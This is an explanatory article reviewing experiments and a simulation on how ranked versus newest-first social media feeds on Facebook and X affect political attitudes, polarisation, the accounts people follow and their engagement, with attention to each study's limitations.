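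The researchers offered several explanations. Three months may be too short, especially for people who had used Facebook for years, and social media is only one of many sources of political information. Some of the posts the newest-first group saw also came from friends whose feeds were still ranked, so an algorithm had influenced what those friends saw and shared.

Meta couldn't suppress the results, and the academics had the final say over what they wrote. Michael Wagner, the project's independent observer, considered the studies rigorous but thought Meta had reduced the researchers' independence by setting the agenda.

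### When the normal feed isn't normal

Facebook's ranked feed changed during this experiment. The company introduced its 63 "break glass" measures around the election, and Bagchi and colleagues argue that these made the ranked feed look better than usual. In a year of data on news from more than a thousand outlets, they found that the share of news views going to untrustworthy outlets was about 24% lower in a period that began on election day and overlapped with the second half of the experiment.

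By a rough calculation, the newest-first feed would have contained more untrustworthy content than the ranked feed even without the emergency measures, but the gap would have been smaller. Untrustworthy content made up about 4.4% of the newest-first feed and 2.6% of the ranked feed, so the newest-first share was 69% higher. If the measures had cut the ranked feed's share by 24% throughout the experiment, its usual share would have been 2.6 ÷ 0.76 = 3.4%, and the newest-first share would have been about 28% higher. The measures overlapped with only about seven of the experiment's thirteen weeks, which would put the difference nearer 47%.

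This calculation assumes that the measures didn't affect the newest-first feed. It also treats the two studies' definitions of untrustworthy content as equivalent, although Guess and colleagues used repeated reports against an account and Bagchi and colleagues used ratings of news outlets. Bagchi and colleagues also can't prove that the measures caused the drop, because Facebook hasn't published when most of them started or what each one did.

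The original researchers published a reply alongside this criticism, Courthouse News reports. Their paper had already conceded that switching people to a different alternative feed might have given different results, but the criticism is about the normal feed they used for comparison. Wagner told the editor of *Science* that Facebook had announced the changes publicly, but that the researchers hadn't discussed them much. According to *Reply to González-Bailón and Lazer*, a later critique of research partnerships with platforms, none of the original papers explicitly mentioned the measures.

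The results on political attitudes are hard to interpret because the experiment may have compared the newest-first feed with an unusually mild ranked feed. If Facebook's ordinary ranking makes people more hostile and the emergency version didn't, the experiment would have missed the effect. A reduction in misinformation alone probably wouldn't have hidden it. *Untrustworthy Sources on Facebook and Instagram in 2020* (2026) describes another experiment from the same election, which cut people's exposure to untrustworthy sources by about 70% and found no measurable effect on their attitudes. But the emergency measures also demoted posts that might incite violence, and that experiment can't show how those posts would have affected attitudes.

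Platforms don't register changes to their algorithms the way researchers can register their study plans in advance, so a company that knows it is being studied could improve its feed while the study runs. Bagchi and colleagues raise this possibility without accusing Meta of it.

### Switching ranking on and off at X

For *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (2026), Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues ran a study without the platform's help. In 2023 X let users choose between a ranked "For you" feed and a newest-first "Following" feed, so the researchers only had to pay people to stay on one of them. They recruited active American users through the survey company YouGov, and 4,965 people completed the study, each taking part for about seven weeks.

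Before the experiment, 76% of the participants were using the ranked feed, which was X's default, and 24% had chosen the newest-first one. The researchers assigned everyone to one of the two feeds at random, whichever they had been using. About half of each group therefore had to switch, which produced two experiments:

| Feed before the study | Assigned to the ranked feed | Assigned to the newest-first feed |
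|---|---|---|
| Newest-first (1,206 people) | Switches ranking on | No change |
| Ranked (3,759 people) | No change | Switches ranking off |

Comparing the two halves of the first row shows the effect of switching ranking on, and the same comparison in the second row shows the effect of switching it off. If everyone had started on the ranked feed, the researchers could have measured only the effect of switching ranking off.

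The four groups gave these answers after seven weeks. Figures are percentages of participants, except policy priorities, which are average scores out of 100.

| | Newest-first throughout | Switched to ranked | Ranked throughout | Switched to newest-first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uses X at least as much as before | 76.8 | 82.1 | 80.5 | 78.9 |
| Policy priorities shared with Republicans | 37.8 | 42.5 | 43.3 | 44.3 |
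| Considers the Trump investigations unacceptable | 19.6 | 25.2 | 23.4 | 22.4 |
| Has no positive view of Zelensky | 33.4 | 40.9 | 41.0 | 40.2 |
| Follows a conservative account | 8.0 | 11.7 | 9.8 | 10.0 |

People who switched ranking on moved to the right on current issues. They gave 4.7 points more priority to subjects such as immigration, inflation and crime. They were 5.5 points more likely to reject the criminal investigations into Donald Trump and 7.4 points less likely to think well of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky. These estimates are imprecise. The true effect on views of Zelensky, for example, could plausibly be anywhere from 2 to 13 points.

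Switching ranking off had no comparable effect on any of these questions. The group that had it switched off was three times as large as the group that had it switched on, so a small sample doesn't explain the result. On a combined index of all the political questions, switching ranking on moved people 0.12 standard deviations to the right. A full reversal from switching it off would have been 0.12 to the left, but the estimate was 0.02 to the right. The published figures imply a margin of error of about 0.04 either way, which makes a full reversal very unlikely.

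Neither switch changed which party people identified with or how they felt about the two parties. The University of St. Gallen's *Algorithm on X effects political views in the USA* (2026) suggests that opinions on current issues can shift in weeks, while party loyalties may take much longer to change.

The first three columns of the table show that, after seven weeks, people who had switched to the ranked feed gave answers close to those of people who had used it all along. We would expect this if ranking had caused much of the original gap between the two kinds of users. But people choose their feeds for many reasons, so this comparison is weaker evidence than the randomised one.

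### Accounts that people keep following

Gauthier and colleagues think the effects of personalised ranking persist after it is switched off because people follow accounts the algorithm shows them and then keep following them. They tested each step of this explanation separately.

1. Some participants installed a browser extension that saved the first 100 posts in both of their feeds. Posts from political activists made up 27% of the ranked feed and 22% of the newest-first one. News outlets fell from 27% to 11%. Conservative posts were about a fifth more common in the ranked feed, while liberal posts were only 3% more common.
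2. People who switched ranking on became more likely to follow conservative accounts, especially conservative activists. They didn't become more likely to follow liberal ones.
3. These choices changed their newest-first feeds too. If they had opened that feed at the end of the study, 9 percentage points more of its posts would have come from conservative accounts than if they had never switched.
4. People who switched ranking off showed no significant change in the kinds of accounts they followed.

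The evidence for the second step comes from a small group, because the researchers could see the followed accounts of only 556 people who had started on the newest-first feed. A difference of 3.7 points in such a group comes to about ten people. The evidence for the third step is also limited to the few hundred participants who ran the extension. The explanation is plausible, and the results at each step are consistent with it, but the evidence for it is weaker than the evidence that people's opinions changed.

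Imperfect compliance probably isn't a serious problem. About 85% of participants said they kept to their assigned feed always or most of the time, and the extension recorded 89% of its users on the right feed. People who use the wrong feed make the two groups more alike, so they tend to shrink the measured effect. Even if 15% of each group had used the wrong feed for the whole seven weeks, the measured difference would be about 70% of the true one.

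A bigger uncertainty is that the two experiments involved different people. Those who had chosen the newest-first feed were slightly older, better educated and more likely to use X for news. Adjusting for these differences didn't remove the asymmetry, but people who deliberately choose a feed may also differ in ways the survey didn't measure, such as how much they want to control what they see.

The shift also seems to have occurred mainly among Republicans and independents, with Democrats' views largely unchanged. Each group had too few people to test this reliably.

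The results come from X in the summer of 2023. X has since rebuilt its ranking system around a single neural network, and nobody has repeated the experiment on the new system. Celia Díaz Catalán, a sociologist quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions* (2026), warns that the results could be different today or in another country. Walter Quattrociocchi, a computer scientist quoted there, thinks the algorithm was promoting whatever engaged people most, which happened to be conservative content at that time and place. If so, the same kind of ranking could push people leftwards elsewhere. The finding that the effects persist may remain valid for longer than the finding that they are conservative, because any feed that introduces people to new accounts could have lasting effects.

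### What a system has done, and what switching it off will undo

The X experiment separates two questions that people often confuse. The first is how the system has changed a person's life or views, and the second is how much of that change would disappear if the person switched the system off now.

Suppose a woman follows 40 accounts that each post five times a day, so her newest-first feed has 200 posts a day. She then uses the ranked feed for two months, where she discovers and follows ten political commentators who each post 20 times a day. When she turns personalisation off, her newest-first feed has 400 posts a day, half of them from the commentators she found through the ranked feed. The feed no longer uses predictions about her, but it is very different from the one she had before.

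Suppose a user's political views, on a scale from 0 to 100, would be at 50 if she had never used the ranked feed. They are at 55 after two months of using it and at 54 after a further two months without it. Ranking moved her views by 5 points, and switching it off reversed 1 of them. An experiment that only switched ranking off would compare 54 with 55 and find almost no effect, even though the 5-point shift had already happened.

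Facebook's participants were in this position, having used a ranked feed for years, so the experiment tested whether three months without it would undo its effects. Gauthier and colleagues argue that the null result therefore doesn't show that Facebook's ranking never influenced anyone's politics. They find some support in experiments where people left Facebook altogether, and so also stopped seeing posts there from the accounts they followed. A 2018 experiment of this kind reduced political polarisation. One in 2020 appeared to lower support for Trump, although the result missed the researchers' own significance threshold.

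But Facebook's ranking may not have had such an effect. Politics made up 13.5% of participants' feeds on Facebook and about half of the posts collected on X, so there was far more opportunity for X's ranking to influence people's politics. The ranked feed also contained less political content than the newest-first feed on Facebook, but more on X. Testing for the effect on Facebook would require an experiment that switches ranking on for people who haven't been using it, and Facebook has few such users.

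If the follow mechanism is right, switching off personalised ranking helps most before someone has followed many recommended accounts. A new user who starts with the newest-first feed may avoid effects that an established user can't easily reverse, though nobody has tested this. The woman in the example would get more of her old feed back by unfollowing the ten commentators than by changing her settings. An app could help by listing the accounts she found through recommendations.

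### Changing the ranking instead of removing it

Switching a feed to newest-first order changes many things at once. On Facebook, it showed people fewer uncivil posts and more untrustworthy ones. A more precise experiment would keep the ranked feed and move only one kind of post.

*Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment that the researchers ran on X without the company's involvement. *Science* published the study in 2025. A browser extension intercepted each participant's "For You" feed before it appeared, and a language model checked every political post for eight warning signs, including hostility to the other party, support for political violence and opposition to cooperation between the parties. The extension treated a post with at least four of these signs as hostile.

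The researchers ran two ten-day experiments in the summer of 2024, with 1,256 people in total. The extension did not change the feeds for the first three days. It then moved hostile posts far down the feed for some participants and inserted extra ones for others, while control groups kept X's own order.

| | Fewer hostile posts | More hostile posts |
|---|---|---|
| Change in exposure to hostile posts | −91% | +23% |
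| Warmth towards the other party, from 0 to 100 | +2.1 degrees | −2.5 degrees |
| Anger while using the feed, from 0 to 100 | −5.1 points | +5.1 points |

Two degrees is small, but it is about as much as Americans' feelings towards the other party have cooled in three years. About three-quarters of participants didn't notice that the extension had affected their experience, so they probably weren't just giving the answers the researchers wanted. The researchers found no significant change in how long people spent on X or how often they liked or reposted. Both effects on warmth were only just statistically significant, and the emotional effects had disappeared by the survey after the experiment. The study doesn't show whether the warmer feelings lasted.

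A larger test suggests that such effects can persist while the new ranking stays in place. In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) gave 9,386 people either the normal ranking or one of five alternatives on Facebook, Reddit and X from September 2024 to February 2025. One ranking promoted posts that showed curiosity or compassion and demoted insults. Others added reliable news, or posts likely to appeal to both Republicans and Democrats.

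On average, the alternatives narrowed the gap between people's feelings towards their own party and the other party by about 1.5 degrees. Time on X rose by 0.32 minutes a day, while time on Facebook and Reddit fell by 0.37 and 0.2 minutes. People reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms, and their well-being and knowledge of the news didn't change. The researchers tested ten main outcomes, which makes a chance finding more likely, but the result on polarisation is close to the one from the earlier experiment. The extension worked only on computers, so participants still got the normal feeds on their phones. Stray and colleagues expect a larger effect if platforms make such changes themselves.

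These studies found changes in affective polarisation, whereas removing ranking altogether had no detectable effect on it on Facebook or X. One likely reason is that a newest-first feed shows hostile posts from every account the user follows, while a re-ranked feed can move them down regardless of who wrote them. But somebody has to decide what counts as hostile, and a platform could use the same method to demote its critics.

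### Effects on a whole debate

Experiments on individuals can miss effects that appear only when everyone's feed changes. *Moving towards informative and actionable social media research* (2025) therefore argues that randomised trials are poorly suited to questions about society-wide polarisation. If a few thousand people stop seeing viral outrage, for example, politicians still have the same incentive to post it.

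In *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement*, Pisani, Gravino and Prevedello (2026) tried to avoid this problem with a simulation. They built a two-stage model from retweets of Italian politicians and news outlets from 2018 to 2022. The first stage estimates whose posts each user sees, based on what similar users retweeted and how often each account posts. The second estimates which of those posts the user retweets. To simulate a newest-first feed, they removed the influence of similar users, so that users saw only accounts they had retweeted the month before, in proportion to how much those accounts posted.

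Retweets fell by an average of 1.5 per user per month, but rose in about a third of the simulated cases. People spread their attention more evenly, by the equivalent of roughly one extra account each. The accounts' audiences also overlapped more, so the debate was less divided into separate camps. This happened in every run when all users got the newest-first feed, and in 86% of runs when only a tenth did.

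In the model, a ranked feed concentrates a user's attention on the accounts that similar people favour. When ranking is switched off, the user's attention spreads across everyone they already retweet, including accounts that are less popular in their own camp.

But the researchers built part of this result into the model. Simulated users can stop retweeting an account but can never discover a new one, so the model can't capture the long-term effects of following that the X experiment found. The politicians and news outlets also post exactly as they did in reality, regardless of which posts the feed ranks highly. The simulation is therefore better evidence about the first month after a switch than about the following year. More overlap between audiences also doesn't necessarily mean that people dislike each other less.

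Pisani and colleagues also searched for a ranking that would improve all three measures. The one they found raised retweets by 3.8 per user, but its effects on attention and on separate camps were only about a tenth as large as those of the newest-first feed. This suggests that a platform could make its feed slightly less divisive without losing engagement, but that going further would reduce engagement.

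### What people give up

A newest-first feed gives each account space in proportion to how often it posts. If someone follows 50 accounts, and 49 post twice a day while the other posts 42 times, that one account fills 30% of the feed. Ranked feeds usually limit this. X, for example, lowers the scores of further posts by the same author. A commentator in Tech Policy Press' *What can we learn from the first studies* objects that a newest-first feed on Facebook has "no penalty applied to hyper-active attention seekers" and would mix their posts with every friend's comments and every group's discussions.

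There is only indirect evidence of how large this problem is. When Pisani and colleagues fitted their model to real data, an account that posted twice as often got more views, but less than twice as many. This suggests that Twitter's ranking limited the reach of heavy posters, although the researchers had to infer views from retweets. On X in 2023, posts from news outlets made up more than twice as much of the newest-first feed as of the ranked one, perhaps partly because the outlets post so often. Someone who uses X to follow the news may consider that an improvement.

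People also discover less. X's newest-first feed leaves out posts from accounts the user doesn't follow, including popular ones that ranking would have shown. In the feeds that Gauthier and colleagues collected, the median post had 933 likes with ranking and 40 in newest-first order, and entertainment accounts supplied 52% of posts with ranking and 42% without. But likes are a poor measure of value, and no experiment has measured how many accounts people missed that they would have been glad to find.

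On Facebook, people who lost the ranked feed saw about two more posts from untrustworthy sources in every hundred, though the emergency measures may have exaggerated the difference. They also saw about one fewer uncivil post in every hundred. Ranking had been filtering out some posts from untrustworthy sources while promoting uncivil ones. A platform that offers a newest-first feed may therefore still need to demote known sources of misinformation, which it can do without making any predictions about the user.

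Meta loses advertising revenue when people spend a fifth less time on its platforms, but the drop suits users who wanted to spend less time there, unless they spend that time on TikTok instead. In the X experiment, switching ranking on or off made no measurable difference to how satisfied people said they were with their lives.
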